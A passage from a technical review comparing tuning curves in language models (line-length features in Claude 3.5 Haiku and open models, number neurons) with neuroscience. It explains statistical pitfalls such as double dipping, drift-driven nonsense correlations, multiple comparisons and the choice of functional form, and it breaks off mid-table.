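Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells on a one-dimensional track, and the units for remaining space to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a particular distance from a wall. In each case, a family of units covers the range of a variable, and each unit is active over its own part of that range. They say the analogies are imperfect.

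Each feature covers one stretch of the line, and these stretches widen steadily as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues liken this to the way brains represent larger numbers less precisely. The place cells in Eliav and colleagues' bats were less orderly, each with several fields of very different lengths.

The features also depend on the method that found them. A crosscoder is trained to describe activations using few features at a time, which encourages it to cut a continuous curve into pieces. Place cells are physical cells, not products of this kind of training. However, crosscoders of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the cuts are not arbitrary.

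Some features did split, however. Three were active over about the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at all line widths, another preferred wide lines, and the third preferred lines close to their limit. Tuning curves over character count alone would make these three look like duplicates.

### Ringing

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe for each count from 1 to 150 and plotted each probe's average response at every count. The response was highest near the probe's own count, fell farther away, then rose again to a smaller side peak. They call this ringing, a term from signal processing for the ripples that appear around a sharp peak.

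Ringing appears when many values are represented in only a few dimensions. Ideally, the vectors for neighbouring counts would be similar and the vectors for distant counts would be at right angles, so that they didn't interfere. But a five-dimensional space can have at most five directions at right angles to one another, and there are 150 counts.

The mathematics is simplest if the counts go round a circle, which has no ends. Gurnee and colleagues start with the ideal table of similarities between all pairs of vectors and look for the best approximation in five dimensions. On a circle, the solution keeps the five strongest Fourier components: a constant, and a cosine and a sine for each of the two slowest waves. If the ideal peak is very narrow, the five have nearly equal weight. The similarity of two counts separated by an angle θ is then

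s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This equals 1 at θ = 0, falls through zero at 72° to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises through zero at 144° to 0.2 at 180°. With 150 counts on the circle, a unit that reads out the direction for count 40 would respond most at 40, with a trough near 84 and a side peak at 115 that is a fifth as high as the main one.

A side peak therefore need not be a second preferred value. The unit in this example responds to a count of 115 only because the vectors for 40 and 115 could not be fully separated. The formula is also a sum of cosines, so a periodic function would fit the unit's curve perfectly, even though nothing in a line of text repeats at the cosines' periods.

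Character counts lie on a line, not a circle, and their tuning curves widen, so the side peaks in Haiku are not at exactly these distances. The ringing doesn't depend on the Fourier construction. In a simulation, the researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing.

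A threshold can hide ringing, just as it can hide the wave in an arithmetic neuron's pre-activation. A threshold at a fifth of the maximum would remove the side peak in the example. Comparing units can help show whether any remaining side peaks are ringing. Ringing should produce side peaks at similar distances from the main peak in all the units that read from the same curve, while a real second preference could be anywhere. In Haiku, the side peaks also grew over the first four layers as the main peaks narrowed, as the crowding explanation predicts.

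### The same curve in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have looked for the same structure in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers five model families, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table gives results for some of the models. The third and fourth columns concern a linear probe for the character count, and the last gives the share of the average vectors' variance that lies in three directions.

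| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Model size explains only part of this. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more parameters, and T-Tech attributes the gap to differences in training text. A readable count is also not enough for accurate newlines. The count was slightly easier to read in the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one got many more newlines right.

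T-Tech then ranked features from published sparse autoencoders by how much their average activation varied with position. Many had hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaked near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model covered almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often sounded plausible but missed their connection with position.

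T-Tech made no interventions, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. In the fifth layer, three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the average vectors. At a line width of 150, ablating these directions raised the error in where the model broke lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while ablating three random directions had no effect.

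The average vectors form something like a helix, and Todd and colleagues fitted one to them. An ideal helix fits individual tokens with an R² of 0.69, which is lower than one might expect from the 96.8%. Ablating the directions of the fitted helix, instead of the three directions of greatest variance, also did little harm at the widths used for the fit. The helix describes the averages well, but it seems to miss some of what the model uses.

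A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Todd and colleagues trained a version of Llama to have a cleaner helix, without training it on line breaks, and its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied the cleaner helix alone into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must have improved something else as well.

This helix also differs from the one for numbers, whose short periods repeat many times between 0 and 99. Both teams found a period of about 155 characters, close to the length of the longest lines they used. The curve therefore makes only one turn, which is not evidence that it repeats. When Todd and colleagues extended the test to lines of 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn, and the R² of the ideal helix dropped from 0.69 to 0.18.

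The attention heads have counterparts in open models. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence was left. One head's output was largest fairly early in the sentence, another's grew from the middle, and the third's was largest just before the end. When the model continued a list of random strings of equal length, the same heads matched the current position to the target length, using the same geometry as Haiku's line-breaking heads. Similar families of units may exist for other ordered quantities, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) describes one for the depth of nested brackets.

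### Looking for single neurons

The units in Haiku are learned features, so they don't show whether any single neuron has such a curve. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such neurons in Gemma 3 4B. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and computed tuning curves for the model's MLP neurons and for the features of a published set of transcoders.

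They treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as two separate units, because a gated neuron can respond to different inputs with each sign. One neuron in layer 20, for example, matched one transcoder feature when its activation was positive and another when it was negative. Averaging its signed activations would have subtracted one unit's tuning curve from the other's.

To find tuned features, they kept every curve that met three conditions:

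- Its peak is between 10 and 70 characters.
- The peak's prominence, its height above the surrounding dips, is at least 0.4.
- The peak's full width at half its height is between 8 and 35 characters.

Across all 34 layers, 142 features passed the filter. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the filter too loose because it accepts any curve with a single bump, even a blunt one. They also found that only 27 of the 142 features (19%) were aligned with a single neuron, meaning that the feature's weights and the neuron's had a cosine similarity above 0.6.

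The proportion was much higher among the best examples. In layer 20, they could match seven of the eight cleanest features to a neuron whose curve peaked at the same place and had a similar width. For one of the seven, though, only the curves were similar and the weights were not aligned. So for at least some of these features, the transcoder had mostly rediscovered a neuron that was already tuned to the character count. (Whether this holds for transcoder features in general is a question for a later section.)

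The eighth feature had a blunter curve, which had a correlation above 0.7 with the curves of 462 neurons, but the feature's weights were not aligned with any of them. Some of the seven accepted matches had correlations as low as 0.44. If Shabalin and Piotrowski had matched units by curve shape alone, they could have paired the eighth feature with any of hundreds of neurons and rejected some of the better matches.

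Tuning curves are easy to match because they contain little information. Position, width and height almost completely describe a smooth bump on a line of 100 characters, and a correlation ignores the height. A weight vector in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A cosine similarity of 0.6 is therefore strong evidence that two units detect the same thing, unlike a correlation of 0.7 between two broad bumps.

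Counting tuned features also doesn't give the number of tuned neurons. In layer 21, two features matched the same neuron, with peaks slightly offset from the neuron's own. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that such splitting may explain the "ringing" in Haiku, but they use the word to mean clusters of features with nearby peaks, not the side peaks on a single curve.

The tuned neurons are in later layers than those where the count most affects line breaking. Features aligned with a neuron first appear in layer 18, where the average vectors begin to form a smooth spiral, and are concentrated between layers 18 and 26. T-Tech's probe for the same model also worked best in layer 18. Yet the count subspace had its strongest causal effect on line breaking in layers 0 to 5, where the averages look more like a line squashed at one end. Ablating tuned neurons in the later layers reduced the accuracy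 of newline predictions only slightly. A researcher who chose layers by how clean the tuning curves looked would have missed layers 0 to 5.

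## When does a curve fit data that contain no such tuning?

Shabalin and Piotrowski's filter accepted any tuning curve with a single bump, and noise can easily produce one. Neuroscientists have traced false tuning to four main causes. A flexible curve can fit the noise in a small number of measurements. Selecting units because their curves look tuned favors units whose noise happens to resemble tuning. Slow drift can make unrelated signals rise and fall together. Finally, if a researcher searches enough units, some will match any given curve by chance.

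### Flexible forms and few measurements

A least-squares fit bends towards the noise as well as the signal. Suppose a form with p adjustable coefficients can match a cell's true curve, and a researcher fits it to n measurements with independent noise of variance σ². If the coefficients are simple multipliers, as in a sum of cosines and sines, the average squared error is

σ²(1 − p/n) on the data used for the fit
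σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh measurements of the same stimuli

When a curve with five coefficients (a constant, two cosines and two sines) is fitted to one measurement at each of eight orientations, its error is 0.375σ² on the fitted data and 1.625σ² on new data, more than four times as large. With ten measurements per orientation (n = 80), the error is 0.94σ² on the fitted data and 1.06σ² on new data.

R² can be high even when the cell has no tuning. With eight measurements, the same form still explains (p − 1)/(n − 1) = 4/7 of the variance on average, or 57%. Averaging ten trials at each angle before fitting doesn't lower this figure, because it shrinks the noise in the eight means and their total variance by the same factor.

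*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gives an extreme example from brain imaging, with 100 patterns of activity across 100 voxels (the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain), recorded under two conditions. A linear classifier gives each voxel a weight and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. With this many weights, some setting separates the two conditions perfectly even if the patterns are random numbers. On new random patterns, the same classifier would be right half the time.

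### Choosing units by their curves

That paper is mainly about "double dipping", using the same data to select units and to measure them. In one simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues generated random responses to seven conditions for 500 channels, which could be neurons or voxels. They compared each channel with seven sinusoidal curves, one peaking at each condition, and grouped the channels by best match. Every group's average response had a strong, statistically significant peak, although the data were pure noise.

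They also ran a version with four conditions, grouping each channel by the condition that gave its largest response. The largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, and the other three average −0.34, so each group's average curve has a peak 1.37 standard deviations above the rest. With about 125 channels in a group, the peak's standard error is only about 0.06. The peak would vanish if the researcher measured the same channels again in the same groups.

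Sorting can also make noise look like a sequence. Researchers often plot each neuron's activity over time as a row and sort the rows by when each neuron fires most. Even a row of noise has a maximum, so the sorted maxima form a diagonal band and the neurons seem to fire one after another. To avoid this, Zhang and Zador (2023) sorted their neurons by time of peak activity on even trials and plotted the activity from odd trials. Noise would not form a diagonal in such a plot.

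The data have to be split into training and test sets before neurons are selected, so that the test data play no part in the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues analysed scans of people who judged pictures of objects, and tried to decode the kind of object and the type of judgement. They first used all the data to choose voxels that differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on odd runs and tested it on even runs. It decoded both variables with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the type of judgement and to about 75% for the kind of object. They found at least one analysis with this kind of flaw in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they think many of the papers' main claims survive.

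A selection rule can favour noise even when it looks unrelated to the result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neurons grouped by their activity before a treatment. Neurons with low activity in the first measurement tend to be more active afterwards, because some of them were low only by chance. Selection can also favour noise when condition B has fewer measurements than condition A. The average at B is then noisier, so a rule that picks units with a high overall response will pick many whose average at B is high by chance, and B will appear to drive them more strongly than A.

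Samples of ordinary text usually contain some numbers less often than others, so ranking units by how much their mean activation varies across numbers favours units whose mean at a rare number is high or low by chance. Selecting units also makes their responses look stronger than they are, as it did for Wu and colleagues' concept neurons.

### Slow drift in two signals

Suppose an electrode slips and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, and most stimuli in those trials happened to appear on the left. The neuron's recorded firing will correlate strongly with the side of the stimulus even if the two are unrelated. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* uses an example like this to explain a problem that the statistician Udny Yule named in 1926.

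In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued that apparent tuning in unrelated neurons had misled researchers studying the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Many studies had reported that neurons there represent action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a choice, and it changes gradually as the animal learns. Researchers usually test for this by regressing a neuron's spike count on the values of two actions, and they classify it as an action-value neuron if it is related to exactly one of them. About 10% of unrelated neurons should pass this test by chance.

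A test for neurons that follow action values accepted 42% of simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, even though the action values came from a separate simulated task. It also accepted 42% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value, so passing the test didn't help tell the two kinds apart. In recordings from unrelated experiments, it accepted 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

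The size of the problem depends on how slowly both signals change. Let a be the correlation between one signal's values on neighbouring trials, and b the same for the other signal. If these correlations fade geometrically over longer gaps, the chance correlation between two unrelated signals over n trials has a variance of roughly

(1/n) × (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

With independent trials, the variance would be 1/n. If a and b are both 0.95, the variance is 19.5 times larger, so 200 trials give about as much information as ten independent ones, and about two-thirds of unrelated pairs would be significant in a standard test at the 5% level. If either signal has no drift, ab is zero and the problem disappears. When both drift, more trials don't help, because the threshold for significance shrinks as fast as the chance correlations do. For random walks, the false-positive rate rises with the number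 of trials.

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed the effect on a large scale. Meijer compared the firing of 40,010 neurons, from public recordings of 58 mice, with the price of Bitcoin at the time, minute by minute. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons. A series of random numbers, which has no drift, correlated significantly with only 4.9%. Removing the slow trends from the prices greatly reduced the number of significant neurons.

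### Tests that allow for drift

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) defines a genuine correlation between two drifting signals as one that would recur if the experiment were repeated. By this definition, a whole session is closer to one observation than to hundreds. Harris simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and tried to predict an unrelated variable from them. The variable either switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials or drifted continuously. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which each method found a relationship that did not exist.

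| Method | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 100 | 100 |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100 | 100 |
| Cross-validation, runs of consecutive trials held out | 54 | 92 |
| Cross-validation, only later trials held out | 1 | 61 |
| Linear shift | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn and tests a model fitted to the rest. This protects against overfitting, but a slow trend continues from the training trials into the test trials, so a false relationship often holds in both.

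The linear shift method compares the middle stretch of one signal with the simultaneous stretch of the other, then with stretches that start earlier or later. A real relationship should be strongest without a shift. The method requires that one signal has no consistent trend from the beginning to the end of every session. In simulations with real tuning to the drifting variable, it detected the relationship only 89% of the time.

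Place-cell researchers usually use the circular shift instead. If a cell has drifted, the circular shift creates a sudden jump where the two ends of the recording meet. The jump makes the shifted data a worse match, so the null scores are too low. Harris found that the circular shift produced many more false positives than the linear shift. This is less of a problem in place-cell studies, because a rat that crosses the floor many times changes position much faster than the cell drifts.

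Shuffling individual time points doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the drift from the null distribution. With such a shuffle, 41.5% of the neurons in Meijer's data still passed. The linear shift reduced this to 4.2%, and comparing each neuron with Bitcoin prices from other dates reduced it to 5.6%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a similar comparison on recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The standard test had found action values in 32% of the neurons, but only 3.6% correlated significantly better with the values from their own session than with those from other sessions. The stricter test does miss more real cases, finding 29% of simulated action-value neurons instead of 42%, but this can't explain such a large drop. Shin, Jang and colleagues later defended the original view in *Robust and distributed neural representation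 of action values* (2021).

Harris found pseudosessions the most reliable method, but they require the experimenter to set the variable by a known random rule. The International Brain Laboratory used them in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), which covers 139 mice and 279 brain areas. The mice turned a wheel to centre a stimulus that appeared mostly on one side for 20 to 100 trials, then mostly on the other. For each session, the researchers used the same random rule to generate typically 200 stimulus sequences that the mouse never saw, and repeated the analysis with each one. Any success at predicting these sequences from the neurons must come from drift or luck, so only better predictions of the real sequence counted as evidence that the neurons encoded it.

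Experimenters don't know what rule a mouse's choices follow, so Meshulam and colleagues fitted a model of each mouse's decisions and used it to simulate choices. The test therefore depends on how good the model is. They had no model for wheel speed, so they used stretches of behaviour borrowed from other mice, which assumes that the mice behave alike. The analysis closest to tuning-curve fitting predicts a neuron's spikes from the task variables. They found no convenient null distribution for it, so they did not report its significance. Such a test is possible but slow. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* ran one by refitting its own model of this kind to 200 borrowed stretches of behaviour.

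### The best of 458,752 neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Suppose a researcher records them all on 40 stimuli and looks for the neuron whose activations correlate best with a particular tuning curve. If every activation were independent noise, how strong would the best correlation be?

A correlation r from n stimuli can be converted to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

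For noise, z is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.164 for 40 stimuli. The largest of 458,752 independent normal draws is on average 4.72 standard deviations above the mean. That gives z = 0.776, which converts back to r = 0.65. The normal approximation is slightly off this far from the mean, and the exact figure is about 0.67.

This result applies to a single curve fixed in advance. If the researcher instead fits each neuron with a cosine of a given period whose peak can fall anywhere, the best correlation rises to about 0.72. If the researcher can also choose among four periods, it rises to about 0.75.

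Real neurons are not independent, so the effective number is smaller, but this makes little difference. The best match among 10,000 independent neurons would still be 0.57. Similarity between neighbouring stimuli matters much more. If the stimuli are consecutive numbers and activations change smoothly from one to the next, 40 stimuli may be equivalent to only ten independent ones. The best match would then be about 0.97.

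Using more stimuli helps if they are independent. With 200 independent stimuli, the best correlation from noise falls to 0.32. Researchers can also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 stimuli and a level of 5%, a neuron would then need a correlation above about 0.715 with the fixed curve. However, the correction assumes that each test is valid. In Meijer's data, 34.7% of neurons still correlated significantly with Bitcoin after a Bonferroni correction, because the underlying test did not account for drift. Researchers can also choose the best neuron on one set of stimuli and measure its correlation on another, where a lucky match has an expected correlation of zero.

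### Which text counts as new?

A transformer has no internal noise, so different texts have to take the place of repeated trials. But tokens within a text are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and usually have almost the same character count, indentation and topic. If a researcher assigns tokens at random to training and test sets, nearly every test token has a very similar token in the training set.

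Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the same error in experiments that treat several measurements from one animal as if they came from different ones. In one issue of a leading journal, 12% of papers made this error and another 36% may have. For text, the remedy is to keep each document entirely in either the training set or the test set. With prompts written for an experiment, whole templates should stay together, so that a curve fitted on "The price in dollars is" has to predict activations after "Her age is". Holding out numbers instead tests whether the functional form predicts activations for numbers between those used in the fit. A curve may pass one test and fail the other. In both cases, the researcher should choose the layer and the units using only the training set.

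Splitting by document does not remove trends that every document shares. The rows of a table always come in order, so a unit that responds only to how far into the text a token is will appear tuned to row number, even in new tables. A researcher can test for this by adapting the borrowed-sessions method, pairing the activations from one document with the row numbers from another. The null distribution then includes the shared trend, so a unit can exceed it only if its activations follow the rows of its own table.

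A neuron can also appear tuned to a variable because it responds to particular tokens. A neuron that detects the token "7" has a sharp peak at 7, whether or not it represents quantity. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, recommends testing a proposed discovery against a benchmark model that contains what is already known. Here the benchmark could be a table of the neuron's average activation for each token, and adding the variable would have to improve predictions in new documents. If the same token occurs with many values of the variable, the researcher can hold the token fixed, for example by measuring a curve over bracket depth only at tokens that consist of a single opening bracket.

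For numbers, another option is to permute the values, for example by relabeling every 17 as 42 throughout the data. This keeps any consistent response to each token but destroys the order, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test with shuffled numbers. It also separates 41 from 42, which share a first digit, so if a unit responds to a leading 4, a curve could still fit its real data better than its shuffled data. A later section covers another kind of baseline, an untrained copy of the model.

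### Four ordered quantities in open models

Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, the study that reported units for bracket depth, shows how these problems can arise together. It covers three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B) and four ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, position in a table, and the size of numbers in web text. It measures the size of numbers by order of magnitude, so 10 to 99 counts as 1 and 100 to 999 as 2.

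At each layer, they trained linear probes on 4,000 tokens and tested them on 1,000 others. For the two Gemma models, they also computed tuning curves for features from published sparse autoencoders. From the features active on more than 5% of tokens, they took the 20 whose average activation varied most across values. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its curve rose or fell almost steadily. The last two columns of the table give the counts for Gemma-2-2B and then Gemma-2-9B, each at the layer with the most selective features.

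| Quantity | Values | Best test score of the probes, by model | Selective, out of 20 | Monotonic, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

The bracket probes were at least 99% accurate on their training tokens, but this is weak evidence because a linear classifier can almost always separate two randomly labelled groups of points if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the limit is about 4,600 points, and 4,000 points is below it. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the probes learned which bracket characters went with which depths in the training tokens, and that these associations failed on the test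 tokens. Ordinary overfitting could produce the same gap between training and test accuracy without any such shortcut.

They compare the test accuracy of 53–57% with a chance level of 9%, or one in eleven. If some depths are more frequent than others, always guessing the most common depth would score above 9%, so the margin over chance may be smaller than it looks.

They also report that the average activations for bracket depth lie close to a line, with over 90% of their variance in one direction. But in the Gemma-2-2B layer they illustrate, depth 0 stands apart and depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. If ten of eleven points nearly coincide, one direction will explain nearly all the variance, whatever order the ten are in. The probe may mostly distinguish tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them.

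The selectivity rule is stricter for some quantities than for others. If the mean is an average over the values on the curve, a selective feature needs more than half of its summed activation at one value for indentation, but only a fifth for table rows. Very noisy curves would often pass. If the averages at each value were independent draws from an exponential distribution, which is roughly the case when a feature is rarely active and few tokens have each value, 19% of curves would count as selective for indentation, 35% for order of magnitude, 43% for brackets and 58% for rows. Well-sampled curves would pass by chance much less often. But Bassi and Tomar ranked the features by the variance of the same curves, which favours noisy ones, and then reported the layer with the most selective features.

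Chance produces monotonic curves far less often. Only 2 of the 362,880 possible orderings of nine values rise or fall steadily. Even with some tolerance for small reversals, noise is an unlikely explanation for four or five monotonic bracket curves out of 20. Those curves could still reflect position in the text, since a token can't be ten brackets deep near the beginning. Some selective features can also be described more simply than as tuned to a quantity. Four were among the top 20 for several tasks in Gemma-2-2B, and all four responded mainly to the value 0, which suggests that they detect the beginning of a structure.

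Numbers gave the worst results. The probes' R² was above 0.93 on training data in every model, but the best test values were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.69. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, R² was 0.99 in training and −2.92 in testing, so the squared error was almost four times that of always guessing the average. When the researchers replaced the activations' components along three directions in that layer with those from a number of a different magnitude, R² fell by another 20, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the probe relied on those three directions, even though it was useless on new tokens.

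The curves of the top number features were erratic, with no clear progression from one magnitude to the next. None was monotonic in any layer examined, but that alone would not rule out orderly tuning, because a family of single-peaked curves like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku could also contain no monotonic curves.

The data may be partly responsible. Web text contains far fewer nine-digit numbers than two-digit ones, so the averages for large magnitudes rest on few examples. Many four-digit numbers are years, so a feature that detects dates would peak at magnitude 3. Gemma and Qwen also process numbers one digit at a time, so when a model processes the first digit of 4,827, the input doesn't yet include the digits that follow. Number curves did predict new responses in Wu and colleagues' study, which placed chosen numbers in prompts.

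## Can the data tell one functional form from another?

Even when a unit's tuning is real, the data may not determine which equation describes it. Neuroscientists met this problem early in cells tuned to orientation. According to Helmer and colleagues, De Valois, Yund and Hepler reported in 1982 that no single function adequately described all the cells they had recorded. Swindale found in 1998 that several functions fitted the same data about equally well, but that the estimate of a cell's preferred angle depended on which function was used.

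An invented cell with a lopsided curve shows how this can happen.

| Orientation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | 112.5° | 135° | 157.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response | 2 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The highest response is at 45°. The best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 55° because it is symmetric and shifts to fit the long tail on the right. It explains about 92% of the variance in the eight responses. A cosine that repeats every 180° explains 82% and peaks at 60°. The summed arrow, which needs no fit, also gives 60°. When the angles are evenly spaced, its direction always matches the peak of the best-fitting cosine, so using the arrow to estimate the peak amounts to choosing a cosine.

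Helmer and colleagues fitted eight functions to neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the monkey's visual cortex. The monkeys saw dots drifting in one direction, or two sets of dots drifting in directions 120° apart, which should produce a curve with two peaks. The tested directions were 30° apart. Nearly every function suited nearly every cell by goodness of fit alone. For one cell, the position of one peak differed by up to 64° across the eight fitted curves, and the position of the dip between the peaks differed by up to 90°.

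They then generated artificial data from known curves, with as much noise as the real recordings. All eight functions fitted most of these data well too, so a good fit was not enough to identify the function that had generated the data. The choice of function also affected conclusions about attention, the subject of the experiment. Most comparisons between conditions gave the same result with every function, but some were significant only with certain functions.

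### Doing without a function

Helmer and colleagues proposed reading features directly from the measured average responses. In their method, the preferred direction is the tested direction with the highest average response, and the dip is the lowest average between the two peaks. The results mostly agreed with those from fitted curves. The method could also describe changes that a Gaussian cannot, such as a peak that widens on only one side.

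The main drawback is low resolution. The preferred direction has to be one of the twelve tested directions, so a cell whose preference moves by 10° may show no change at all. Width estimates are affected more: in one condition with a single set of dots, the median width at three-quarters of the peak's height was 90° when measured by the rules and 62° when measured from each cell's best-fitting function. The highest of twelve noisy averages also tends to be above the true peak, and a list of features can't be used to predict the response to an untested direction.

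Resolution matters less in a language model, because a researcher can prompt it with every whole number from 1 to 100, leaving no whole numbers in that range to interpolate. The researcher still needs a function to predict the activation at 500 from those measurements.

### Peaks and slopes in the monkey brain

Researchers have disagreed about whether the tuning curves of number neurons peak or slope, and about whether the brain represents numbers on a linear or a compressed scale.

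Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, trained monkeys to remember how many dots a display contained and recorded 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex. About a third of the cells responded most to one number from 1 to 5 and progressively less to numbers farther from it. The curves had a longer tail towards larger numbers, as expected if they were symmetric on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, a cell that prefers 4 would respond equally to 2.7 and 6, because both differ from 4 by a factor of 1.5. On a linear scale, 2.7 is 1.3 below the peak and 6 is 2 above it.

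To find the right scale, they averaged the responses of cells that preferred the same number, plotted the averages on four scales and fitted a Gaussian on each. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it should fit best on the scale that makes the curves symmetric. The table gives the mean r² of the fits.

| Scale | While the dots were visible | While the monkey remembered them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.84 |
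| Power of 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Power of 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The comparison is fair in that the Gaussian has the same number of parameters on every scale. All three compressed scales fit significantly better than the linear one. But each curve had only five points, and the compressed scales differed little from one another. Nieder and Miller describe the differences in fit as consistent but small, and note that a curve plotted on the wrong scale would still fit fairly well.

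They also tested the symmetry directly. Let n_s and n_l be the numbers below and above the preferred number n at which the response has fallen to 75% of its maximum. On a logarithmic scale they should be equally far from n, which means that

(n_s / n) × (n_l / n) = 1

The average was 1.10 while the dots were visible and 1.02 during the delay, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.09. But a curve that is symmetric on a linear scale and falls to 75% at 0.75n and 1.25n would give 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.94, so this test barely separates the two scales.

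Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found sloping curves in a different part of the brain. They used a much wider range of numbers, showing monkeys 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots. Of the 57 cells they recorded, 35 were sensitive to the number, and 30 of those responded most to the smallest or the largest number. In a regression, 14 cells fired significantly more as the number rose and 17 fired significantly less.

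These data also hardly distinguished a linear scale from a logarithmic one. For the rising cells, the average correlation was 0.86 with the number and 0.82 with its logarithm, and the two scales fitted equally well. For the falling cells, it was −0.73 with the number and −0.82 with its logarithm, and the logarithmic scale fitted slightly better.

The tested range can make one form look like the other. In an experiment with one to five dots, a cell whose response rises with number would seem to peak at five. In an experiment that stops at 32, a cell that peaks at 50 would seem to rise steadily. The brain may well have both kinds of cell. In the models of counting that Roitman and colleagues discuss, units with sloping tuning curves provide the input to units with peaked ones.

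Behavioural data provide a separate test of functional form. In *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity*, observers who had adapted to 50 dots mostly underestimated smaller groups and overestimated larger ones. A set of peaked channels predicts errors in both directions, whereas a pair of channels with opposite slopes predicts errors in only one.

### Peaks and slopes in 17 language models

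Wu and colleagues had the same problem in language models. They gave each of 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the prompt "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, and recorded the MLP neurons' activations at the number. In each model, they chose the neuron with the strongest linear correlation with n on some of the numbers and measured its correlation on the others. The held-out correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.98. They split the numbers at random, so the held-out numbers lay among those used to choose the neuron. The result shows that activations change steadily from one number to the next, but not that they would keep doing so beyond 40.

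In each model, none of the 30 neurons with the strongest linear correlations was bell-shaped, but the ranking explains this. A neuron counted as bell-shaped if a quadratic curve had an R² at least 0.15 higher than a straight line's and turned between 5 and 36. If a neuron's linear correlation is above about 0.92, the line already has an R² above 0.85, and the quadratic can't add another 0.15. A top 30 made up of such neurons therefore cannot contain a bell, even if there are bells elsewhere in the model. A bell could enter a top 30 with weaker correlations, but the ranking would still work against it, because a symmetric hump centred on the middle of the range has a linear correlation of zero.

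They then fitted quadratics instead, splitting the numbers into even and odd, and ranked the neurons by R² on the held-out numbers. They found hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons in every model, though the number in the top 30 varied between model families. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a neuron's curves for digits and for number words, averaged over all well-tuned bell-shaped neurons in a model.

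| Family | Models | Bells among the top 30 | Digit–word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
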